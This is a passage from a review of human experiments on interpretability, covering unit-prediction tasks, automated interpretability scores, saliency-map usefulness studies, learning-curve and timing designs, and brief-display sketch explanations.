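With synthetic references, accuracy at the medium level was close to chance, and the team did not test them on harder levels. The paper doesn't establish why they did so badly. One reason is that accuracy with them was already low. People scored 65% with them in the earlier online replication on GoogLeNet, and the same calculation would reduce this to 60%. Another reason may be that an optimized image shows the unit's preferred pattern at full strength, while a photograph from the 99th percentile may contain only a faint or partial version, such as a few feathers at the edge of the picture. A person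 who has seen only a dense swirl of feathers may not connect the two, whereas natural references show feathers as they look in photographs.

Participants did worse on almost every unit as the queries became less extreme, but the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score on the easy level. Some units that seem well understood are therefore probably understood only at their extremes. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at all levels, but the team found the same pattern in those 63 alone.

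### Is the harder task fair?

Someone could object that the harder levels test participants on something the references never showed. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to dogs and moderately to cars. The references would all show dogs, but a query from the 95th percentile might show a car, and no participant could be expected to get this right.

To check for this problem, the team plotted the distribution of activations for each of 15 randomly chosen units. If dogs and cars formed separate groups, the distribution should have separate peaks. Each plot showed a single peak with smoothly thinning tails. The team concluded that the less extreme queries probably reflect the same behaviour of the unit as the references.

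This is reassuring only about the most obvious version of the problem. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder tasks used the two ResNets. A mixture can also produce a smooth curve. For example, if dogs produce activations between 4 and 8 and cars between 2 and 6, the two groups overlap and the combined distribution may well have one peak.

However, this objection matters less when the score is used to judge explanations than it would if the score were meant to measure the participants' ability. If a unit responds moderately to cars, an explanation that shows only dogs is incomplete, and a low score correctly reflects this. A better explanation might include photographs from several levels of activation, and researchers could use the same task to test whether that helps.

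### Repeat participants and the released answers

The team allowed each person to take part only once, because people who had already done 40 trials with feedback might do better the second time. Technical problems let some people in again, so the team removed their answers and recruited replacements. The published scores therefore come from people who were new to the task.

This precaution is meant to reduce bias from learning, but it doesn't measure how much participants learned. They saw each unit only once, so they could not memorize anything about it, but they could still get better at comparing the images during the 40 main trials.

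The team released its data so that other researchers could build automatic measures of interpretability. According to the paper, the dataset contains 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks. The record for version 1.0 of *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives lower numbers, over 120,000 and over 69,000. Each response consists of the participant's choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time.

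If these data include the order of the trials, they could show how people's performance changes with practice. The 1,900 sessions that passed the checks contain 19,000 answers from the first ten main trials and as many from the last ten. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, so even a gain of one or two points would be detectable. Reaction times could show whether people also became faster, and if they became faster but less accurate, that would suggest boredom. But neither the paper nor the dataset's record mentions trial order or a code that links the answers of one person.

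The team rejected 10,570 responses, equal to about 264 sessions, only because they came from people who had taken part more than once. If the data allow it, comparing each person's first and later sessions would show whether a full session of practice helps. The result would need some caution, because people who return may be those who found the task easy, and their later session may have involved a different network.

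### Software in place of participants

The nine-network study cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units, while GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000. Several researchers have therefore tried to use software to predict how people would score.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to imitate participants' choices with a program. The program uses LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, to compare each query with the nine strongly activating references, and picks the query that most resembles any one of them. On ResNet-50, its agreement with participants reached 0.71 in the early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and was weaker in later layers. The program ignores the weakly activating references, so it can't imitate people who answer by elimination.

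Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024) presented a more accurate method in a workshop paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, gives the full account. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a newer similarity measure that its designers adjusted to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

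The program first calculates the average similarity $s(q, E)$ between a query $q$ and a set of references $E$. With $E^+$ for the strongly activating references and $E^-$ for the weakly activating ones, it then works out how much more each query resembles $E^+$ than $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The predicted probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the correct query $q^+$ and the wrong one $q^-$:

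$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}.$$

The score of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how decisively the program responds to a difference in similarity, and is the only number that the team fitted to human data, using 5% of the units in the released dataset. (The paper gives its value as 0.16. Because DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a score above 66%, yet many units score over 90%. The program presumably divides by this number.)

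Suppose the correct query has a similarity of 0.55 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while the wrong query has similarities of 0.28 and 0.33. The differences are 0.25 and −0.05, which are 0.30 apart. Dividing 0.30 by 0.16 gives 1.875, and the predicted accuracy is 87%.

Across single units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. A perfect program would have reached only about 0.82, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and is noisy. Across network averages, the correlation was 0.98.

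Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the program's predictions on units that no participant had seen. They used the program to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to do the usual task on them. People scored highest on the units predicted to be easy and lowest on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between. This is much stronger evidence that the program can predict difficulty than a correlation with existing data.

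They then ran the program on more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 80% to 91%, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The networks differed mostly in their share of very hard units, because the best units scored about equally well in every network. The result supports the nine-network study on a far larger sample, but it has the same weaknesses as the task, including elimination.

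The program measures only how much pictures look alike and has no information about what a unit responds to. It can still predict people's scores almost as well as the noise allows, so people probably also rely mainly on overall resemblance in this task. Even units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of them respond to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's images look alike, but not that the unit does anything useful.

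The program can't replace experiments on practice, fatigue or time, because it treats the fortieth trial exactly like the first and has no reaction time. The value of $\alpha$ reflects people who had a few practice trials, feedback and plenty of time. The right value might differ for people with an hour of training or a three-second deadline, and finding it would again require participants. Better-trained people might also stop relying on resemblance, and then no value of $\alpha$ would fit them.

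Zimmermann and colleagues also mention the risk that engineers who train networks to achieve high machine scores may produce networks that score well but remain obscure to people. Regular human tests would be needed to notice this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) follows this principle. It proposes automatic measures of how clear a unit's examples are and whether they mix several meanings, and includes user studies to compare those measures with people's perception.

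### Do people understand learned features better?

All the scores in the nine-network study are for single units. If a network spreads one concept over many units, a combination of units might be easier to understand than any single one. Machine scores suggest a possible gain of this kind in one layer of a ResNet-50, where the average was 85% for the original units and up to 92% for the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a layer of GoogLeNet that already scored 91%, the autoencoders brought no clear benefit.

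Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, first titled *Local vs distributed representations*. They started from 80 units of ResNet-50, based on those in the nine-network study, and 80 of VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to split these activations into ten recurring patterns, each a weighted combination of units. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest in the 300 photographs and used it to choose a new set of references and queries.

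Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the checks. Each did nine practice trials and 40 main trials, with either units or learned patterns. In the second and third experiments, the team chose weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. If the strong references showed monkeys, for example, the weak ones did too where possible, so participants could no longer succeed just by telling monkeys from everything else.

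| Network | Weak references | Units | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Lowest in the ranking | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned patterns scored four to nine points higher than units each time, and their scores were higher in deeper layers. They also influenced the network's output at least as much as the units they replaced. The ResNet-50 score for units in the first row is about four points below the 83% found in the nine-network study. Colin and colleagues count this as a successful replication, though the margins of error don't quite overlap. They used slightly different layers and chose their photographs from a smaller collection, which may explain the gap.

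The method used to find the patterns may have raised their scores. Sorting the activations from 300 photographs into ten groups is likely to put similar-looking photographs together, even if the network as a whole doesn't use those patterns consistently. The paper calls for tests of patterns learned from a whole layer, and reports that matching by category only partly removed the shortcut.

The comparison between networks is perhaps more important. People did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 when tested with units, but 3.6 points better on ResNet-50 when tested with learned patterns, a significant difference. ResNet-50's patterns were also spread over more units, which could explain why testing its units one at a time had hidden the advantage. The same might be true of the larger networks in the 2023 study, so that study's result applies to units but may not apply to everything a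 network has learned.

The 2026 experiment by Colin and colleagues addressed both problems. It used sparse autoencoders trained on whole layers of six vision transformers, and replaced the two-option format with a task that elimination can't solve, clicking on the place in a new photograph where a feature is active. The score depends on the share $p$ of the photograph's pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one. If $p_\mu$ is this share for a pixel of average activation, then a click above the average scores

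$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}.$$

For instance, with $p_\mu = 0.8$ and $p = 0.96$, the score is 0.9. Below the average, the score falls linearly to 0.

Two transformers trained in the traditional way on labelled photographs scored 86.0 (ViT-B) and 80.3 (the smaller ViT-S) out of 100. The newer general-purpose models CLIP, DINOv3, SigLIP and DINOv2 scored 79.7, 79.6, 71.4 and 71.0, all below the traditional model of the same size. In a second task, participants described features in their own words, and ViT-B again did better than the four newer models. So the 2023 finding that newer networks are no easier to understand also holds for recent models and learned features.

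A score of 0.5, which the paper describes as the chance level, is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation. Someone who clicks at random scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, or 0.35 in the example. The more a feature concentrates on a small area, the higher $p_\mu$ tends to be and the lower a random click scores on average. Despite this disadvantage, models with more concentrated features scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The scoring rule therefore can't have produced this result, though a correlation across six models is weak evidence for a general law. In the nine-network study, the contrast within a unit's activations had not predicted which units people understood. Both findings could be right, because one compares whole models and the other compares units, and because the studies measured concentration differently.

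*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) collected opinions instead of predictions. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four synthetic images for each of 100 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which method had produced each set. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, got higher ratings than MACO and another competitor. It is not yet known whether its images would also help people predict where a feature is active.

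## Experiments that train people and then test them

In the matching tasks, participants could look at the reference images while they answered, so they didn't have to remember anything about the unit. Other researchers take the explanations away before the test. Their participants first study examples of a network's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for new inputs. If the explanations taught them something general about the network, they should predict better than participants who studied without explanations.

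### The usefulness score

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this design to compare six kinds of saliency map in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three sessions, participants on Mechanical Turk studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images. The explanation groups saw a saliency map with each study image but not with the test images. During the test, everyone could look back at the last five study examples, so their scores depended less on memory.

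The usefulness score after $K$ study examples is

$$U_K = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying } K \text{ examples with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after studying the same } K \text{ examples without explanations}}.$$

Both groups get the same practice, so the score measures what the explanation adds. In the first task, people who had studied five images with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people who had studied them without maps, so $U_5 = 77.6/55.7 \approx 1.39$. After ten images the scores were 85.7% and 66.2%, a ratio of 1.29, and after fifteen they were 84.1% and 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. The overall score is the average of the three ratios, 1.34, which means the maps led to about a third more correct predictions.

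### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In the first task, an InceptionV1 distinguished huskies from wolves. The team had trained it on biased photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to discover this. In the second task, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 labelled photographs as "kit fox" or "red fox", which it often confuses. The networks were wrong on half of the husky and fox images, so participants who just named the animal would score 50%.

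The analysis covers 723 of the 1,150 participants, about 30 in each of eight groups per task. Six groups saw saliency maps and one saw no explanation. The last group saw a control map of what stands out to the human eye, computed without using the network. This control tested whether any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
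|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(Integrated gradients adds up the gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how the output changes.)

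Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on huskies, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better on leaves. No map helped on foxes. The plain gradient was among the worst maps for huskies and the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that which maps help depends on the size of the cue the network uses. A coarse map is good at showing that a network relies on the background, while the leaf network seems to use veins and leaf edges, which only a fine map can show.

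The control group provides only thin evidence for another of the team's conclusions, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Each group gave about 630 answers per task, so the standard error of a usefulness score is at least 0.04, and the control scores of 0.95 and 0.94 are little more than one standard error below 1.

### Why did the maps fail on foxes?

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why the maps failed on the fox task, and their measurements did not support two of them. The maps might not have reflected what the network used, but scores on an automatic measure of this did not set the fox task apart from the others. The maps might also have been too complicated, but their complexity, measured by how well they compress as image files, did not explain the failure.

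The team favours a third reason: a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the participant still doesn't know whether their width, colour or pointedness matters. This should be a problem mainly when the highlighted regions look alike in both classes. The team measured this similarity with LPIPS, the program that Klindt and colleagues later used to imitate participants. The similarity was high for all six maps on foxes, between 0.38 and 0.41, and mostly lower on the other tasks.

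One of the team's own results doesn't fit the overall correlation. On leaves, the regions that integrated gradients highlighted had a likeness of 0.411, as high as any on foxes, yet these maps helped significantly. The correlation is also based on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

*CRAFT* (2022) used the same three tasks to test a method that shows what a network detects in a photograph as well as where. The method splits the network's activations into concepts and shows participants image crops that contain each concept, along with maps of where the concepts appear in the photograph. Thomas Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, presents it as a move from "where" to "what". The method scored 1.53 on huskies, 1.15 on leaves and 0.87 on foxes, which means people predicted the fox network worse with the concepts than with no explanation.

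The network's confusions may follow no pattern simple enough for a person to put into a rule, in which case neither a "where" nor a "what" explanation could teach such a rule. Without explanations, people scored 59%, 62% and 59% in the three fox sessions, so more examples didn't help them either.

*VisionLogic* (2025) later repeated the design with newer explanations. Its method blurs parts of an image until a feature of the network switches off, then shows people the part responsible. Of 531 people recruited, 465 passed the checks. The team replaced the leaves with otters and beavers and ran every condition again. The method scored 1.25 on huskies, 1.10 on otters and beavers, and 0.98 on foxes, so the fox task remained unsolved.

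The scores from these papers are hard to compare. The concept method from *CRAFT* scored 1.53 on huskies in its own paper and 0.89 in *VisionLogic*. *CRAFT* compared new participants with the no-explanation group from 2021, while *VisionLogic* recruited all its groups together, on another website, and used adapted image sets. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, and each paper reported that its own method was the best.

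Another problem is that the maximum usefulness score depends on the task, so scores are safer to compare within one task than between tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the score can't exceed 1 divided by the accuracy without explanations. That accuracy was 89% for otters and beavers, which limits the score to 1.12. People who had studied the *VisionLogic* explanations predicted 98% of the outputs, which gave a score of 1.10 and an error rate 83% lower than without explanations. On huskies, the score was higher, at 1.25, but the error rate was only 54% lower.

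### Testing the same people before and after

Hase and Bansal also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. This matters for methods such as LIME, which approximates the classifier near one input with a weighted sum, because the explanation includes the predicted output.

Their forward simulation test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and then predicted the same new inputs a second time. While predicting, they saw no explanations and could not look back at the examples. The change between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations.

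In the counterfactual test, participants could see an explanation of the original input while they answered, but not one of the edited input. The edit changed the output in half the cases, so always copying the original output would score 50%.

The data come from 39 tests with 2,166 answers. Participants saw LIME, rules that guarantee an output with high probability (Anchor), the most similar known case (prototype), a series of small edits that flips the output (decision boundary), or a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

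| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are between 8 and 13 points. Only two of the twenty changes are significant at the 5% level: LIME on tables ($p = 0.014$) and prototypes in the counterfactual test ($p = 0.032$). About one of twenty tests would be significant by chance, so neither result is secure.

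Colin and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the explanations second, after they had already studied the examples and answered the test questions once. They might have improved even without explanations. Hase and Bansal had no group that studied the examples twice without explanations, which would have shown how much practice alone helped.

Their results still allow a rough check, because repetition should raise the scores for all five methods. In the forward test the average change was only 0.2 points, so repetition probably had little effect there, unless the explanations did harm that cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test scores rose for all five methods, by 6 points on average, and the prototypes were only 3.5 points above the average. Either every kind of explanation helped or people were better at the second attempt, so the objection is much stronger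 for this test.

Participants may also forget what an explanation taught them before they are tested. Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned until the prediction phase. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduces this problem by alternating between training and testing, and the husky, leaf and fox tasks gave participants access to recent examples for the same reason.

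### Feedback against explanations

An earlier experiment compared the benefit of explanations with the benefit of feedback. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, studied a network that answers questions about photographs, choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. The network had odd but regular habits. Asked about the colour of the grass, it tended to name a dominant colour in the picture, even if there was no grass. A shorter version with additional conditions followed in Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*

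Each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", paired with 100 photographs. The first 50 were for practice and the last 50 were the test. Some participants predicted the network's exact answer, and others predicted only whether it would answer correctly. During practice, the feedback groups learned the result after every photograph and saw a running score. Nobody received feedback during the test.

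| | Exact answer | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 31.4% | 58.3% |
| People without feedback | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| People with feedback | 51.1% | 75.8% |

The simple rule for predicting the network's exact answer is to always choose the answer it gives most often to that question. For predicting whether the network will be right, the rule is to always say that it will.

Feedback added 30 percentage points in one task and 13 in the other. Learning the network's most common answer to each question would account for 10 points of the larger gain, raising the score from 21% to 31%. People without feedback could not know, for example, that the network answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". To gain the other 20 points, people with feedback must also have learned how the network's answers depend on the photograph. The running score may also have helped by motivating them.

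The explanations were a bar chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), maps of the image regions and question words it gave most weight to, and Grad-CAM maps. None significantly improved on feedback alone. In the 2018 version, they also made no significant difference when people saw them only during practice, or only during the test and without any feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

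In the 2017 version, only 14 people saw each kind of explanation in each task. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is $12\sqrt{2/14} \approx 4.5$ points. A five-point improvement from explanations could easily have gone unnoticed, but a 30-point improvement could not.

Feedback is not always more useful than explanations. In the 2021 husky task, all participants saw the network's outputs while studying, which gave them much the same information as feedback, yet Grad-CAM maps still added 21 points. The husky network relied on a single cue that a map can highlight, whereas a map of a photograph can't show which words the question-answering network favored or how badly it counted.

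Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had some participants practise on groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which the network had given the same answer, and guess that answer. These participants did better during practice than those who saw single photographs (68.7% correct against 49.3%), but worse in the test, which used single photographs for everyone (41.6% against 51.1%). A researcher who measured only practice performance would therefore have recommended the worse method. The groups made the common pattern obvious, but participants then had trouble recognizing it in one photograph at a time.

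### How quickly people learn

A learning curve shows accuracy against the amount of practice. The three sessions of the 2021 study provide a short one. These are the averages over all eight groups:

| Images studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.2% | 78.5% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 71.2% | 83.0% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 72.4% | 82.2% | 57.1% |

On the husky and leaf tasks, people improved between the first and second sessions but hardly at all after that. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, with new test images each time, so easier images in the second session could produce the same pattern.

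The curves also hint at whether practice reduces the benefit of saliency maps. On leaves, the six groups with maps led the no-explanation group by 11 points after five images, 8 after ten and 5 after fifteen, so the maps may only have saved people some practice. On huskies, the lead was 12, 8 and then 13 points, so people without maps didn't seem to be catching up. The no-explanation groups had only 30 people each, so the narrowing on leaves may well be chance.

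People also seem to have learned quickly in the question-answering experiment. If accuracy with feedback had risen steadily from 21% to 51% during practice, it would have averaged about 36% over the 50 practice photographs. It averaged 49.3%, nearly as high as in the test. If the practice photographs were about as hard as the test ones, people must have learned most of what they were going to learn within the first few photographs.

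Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recorded a learning curve trial by trial. Their 200 participants saw jagged lines, each with a small peak or valley added. A simulated AI called a line "Class A" if it contained an added peak and "Class B" if it contained an added valley. Each line had other bumps of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. They did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The heatmap was visible throughout, but it showed only where to look, not the class.

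The four groups differed in how well the heatmap covered the right place. People predicted 69% of the test trials correctly with full overlap, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% overlap and 52.5% with 55% overlap. During practice, only the group with full overlap was reliably above chance, from the seventh trial on. The practice curve plots cumulative accuracy, so each point includes the guesses from the first trials. By the end of practice, people were probably doing better than the curve suggests.

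An average curve can also misrepresent individuals. In the group with accurate heatmaps, some people scored very high and others stayed near 50%. If half of a group suddenly understands the rule, some on the third trial and others on the tenth, the average rises smoothly to a level that hardly anyone scores at. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the peak or valley afterwards, so some may have predicted well without being able to state the rule.

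Baer and colleagues did not test a group without heatmaps, so their curves can't show how much people would have learned from feedback alone. A simulated AI with one fixed rule is also much easier to learn than most deep networks.

### What a clean test of practice needs

None of these experiments measures how the benefit of an explanation changes with practice. A clean test would need at least three things.

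To measure the effect of practice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of it, rather than let them practise until they reach a set standard. If everyone does the same practice, people are more tired in later trials than in earlier ones, and the material often differs too.

Second, the test would need inputs that nobody has seen, unlike the repeated trials in Tübingen, and the same ones for every group.

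Third, the experiment would need groups that practise without explanations, one for each amount of practice. Otherwise, people who get used to the task, the buttons and the network's typical behaviour will seem to have learned from the explanation.

The closest recent study is *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which randomly assigned 335 people to practise predicting the outputs of a classifier of tabular data with no explanation, with feature importance or with feature attribution. Feature importance shows how much an attribute mattered for an output, and feature attribution also shows in which direction it pushed the output. The data described wines, forests or people's incomes, with five attributes each. In each of two sessions, participants did 10 practice trials with feedback, followed by 18 test trials with explanations and 18 without.

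When everyone was tested without explanations, the people who had practised with them generally did better than those who had not, although the details varied between the three datasets. This is some of the best evidence that people can retain what they learn from explanations, but it has two weaknesses. People with explanations predicted every practice example twice, first without the explanation and then with it, so they also put more effort into each one. And only one person in seven practised without explanations, or about 16 people per dataset.

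Rawshan and colleagues varied the amount of practice only in a simulation. They used interviews and test answers to build a computer model of how people remember and compare examples, and gave it between 1 and 13 practice examples. Without explanations at the test, the simulated participants improved with practice and then levelled off. When they could see attributions, they did equally well regardless of how much they had practised. This is unsurprising because the attributions add up to the output, so a person can read off the answer by comparing the lengths of coloured bars. The team describes such simulations as a source of hypotheses that still need to be tested with real participants.

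| Study | Amount of practice assigned at random | New inputs at test | Separate group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | No, only feedback varied | Yes | Yes |
| Hase and Bansal | No | Yes, but the same in both rounds | No |
| Colin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baer and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Rawshan and colleagues | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes |

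A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026, including work on tutorials and onboarding, found no experiment that meets all three conditions. Psychology or medical journals may contain one.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The simplest version has four groups, with short or long practice and with or without explanations. The question is whether the benefit of the explanation differs between short and long practice, which means comparing two differences. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the benefit, at the usual 5% significance level, requires

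$$n \approx \frac{4 \times 15^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{10^2} \approx 71$$

people per group. That makes 284 people in total, fewer than Rawshan and colleagues recruited.

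## Experiments that limit or score time

Time is easier to vary than practice, because an experimenter only has to change a setting in the program that runs the trials. But most experiments on explanations let people answer whenever they are ready. The others limit or score time in quite different ways, so results from one kind of experiment often don't apply to another.

| How the experiment treats time | What it can show | What it leaves open |
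|---|---|---|
| No limit, with reaction times recorded | How long people choose to take, and how well they do at that pace | How well they would do with less time |
| A deadline for the answer | How well people do when they have to hurry | Whether they ran out of time for looking or for thinking |
| A brief display of the image | What people take in at a glance | Whether a second look would have changed the result |
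| A score that rewards speed | A single ranking of explanations that differ in both speed and accuracy | Whether speed or accuracy produced the ranking |

A brief display limits how long a person can look at an image, while a deadline limits how long they have to answer. Someone who sees a drawing for a tenth of a second may then spend a minute deciding what it showed, whereas someone with a ten-second deadline can look back and forth between several images. The unit-prediction task puts up to twenty images on the screen, so showing them for only a tenth of a second would make the task impossible with any explanation.

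### Information per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a score that combines speed and accuracy. They call it the information transfer rate:

$$ITR = \frac{I(H, M)}{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the average time per answer in seconds, and $I(H, M)$ is the mutual information between the participants' answers $H$ and the model's outputs $M$. It measures, in bits, how much a participant's answer reveals about the model's output:

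$$I(H, M) = \sum_{h,\,m} p(h, m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h, m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}.$$

If there are two equally common outputs, and people match each of them with probability $p$, this simplifies to

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 bits for guessing and 1 bit for perfect answers.

Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted books into nine categories by their descriptions, or labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Nine people classified each text. For each answer, the computer randomly chose to show the plain text, the text with three words highlighted by LIME, or the text with three words highlighted by COVAR, a simple method that picks words that tend to occur with the predicted label. Timing started when the worker clicked a button to reveal the text. The model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, not a deep network, so the scoring method matters more for this report than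 the ranking of the explanations.

For the film reviews, the score can also compare people's answers with the true labels. Without highlights, people gave the true label for 78.0% of the reviews and took 8.91 seconds on average. The simplified formula gives 0.240 bits per answer, or $0.240/8.91 \approx 0.027$ bits per second. With COVAR, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 6.66 seconds, which gives 0.378 bits per answer, or $0.378/6.66 \approx 0.057$ bits per second. The paper reports slightly different rates, 0.028 and 0.060, probably because the formula is simplified and people did not do equally well on positive and negative reviews. The rate roughly doubled because each answer carried 58% more information and people answered 34% faster.

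The main results compare people's answers with the model's outputs. In the table, "correct" refers to the true label and the rate refers to the model's output.

| Task | Measure | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Correct | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books | Seconds per answer | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Books | Bits per second | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Film reviews | Correct | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
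| Film reviews | Seconds per answer | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Film reviews | Bits per second | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

COVAR raised the rate by 21% on books and by 260% on film reviews. In a separate test on the books, highlighting randomly chosen words lowered the rate by 4.5%, so colouring words doesn't help by itself.

These numbers measure how well people's answers matched the model's, although the instructions asked for the correct label and the workers did not know that a model was involved. By the simplified formula, their answers matched the model's for about 74% of the film reviews without highlights and about 88% with COVAR, which is more often than they were right. Highlights can produce this pattern by revealing the model's output. If the three highlighted words are "superb", "fun" and "charming", a hurried worker can click on "positive" without reading the rest, even when the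 review turns negative in the last line.

Schmidt and Biessmann treat this pattern as a sign of too much trust. They divide the rate for the model's outputs by the rate for the true labels, and a result above 1 means that people follow the model more closely than the truth. COVAR scored 1.215 on film reviews, and every other condition scored below 1. Both rates come from the same answers, so the time people take to decide cancels out, although their paper describes the ratio as capturing it too. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that the ratio measures agreement rather than reliance. The workers had never heard of the model, so they could not have relied on it.

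The information transfer rate also fixes how much speed counts relative to accuracy. In the earlier example, a written explanation brings people to 80% accuracy in twelve seconds and a picture brings them to 72% in three. The written explanation scores 0.023 bits per second and the picture 0.048, about twice as much. That weighting may suit someone sorting thousands of product descriptions, but it doesn't suit a doctor.

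Mutual information also doesn't distinguish correct answers from reversed ones. On a two-option task, answers that are wrong 90% of the time carry as much information about the output as answers that are right 90% of the time. Participants in the MACO study who probably had the task backwards would have scored well on the rate. Researchers who use the rate should report accuracy and time next to it, as Schmidt and Biessmann did.

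### Sketches at a glance

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, tested explanations that were shown very briefly. Their network recognizes six facial expressions through action units, which are muscle movements such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw. Each explanation is a 24-stroke sketch of the face. The program starts from lines in the photograph that matter to the network's output, then adjusts the strokes to make the sketch more similar to the photograph and to the name of the predicted expression. It measures both similarities with CLIP, a network that compares images with text.

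In each trial, participants saw a cross for one second, random lines for a tenth of a second, a picture of a face, and random lines again. The picture stayed on the screen for 33.3, 66.7, 100, 133.3 or 166.7 milliseconds. The second set of lines kept people from processing the picture further after it disappeared. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three action units, with no deadline. The expression the network predicted counted as correct. Guessing among the six expressions would score 16.7%.

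The picture was one of six kinds:

- the original photograph
- a Grad-CAM saliency map on its own
- the photograph with its less important regions masked out
- an outline of the main facial features
- a sketch by CLIPasso, an earlier program that draws a photograph without regard to action units
- a SketchXplain sketch

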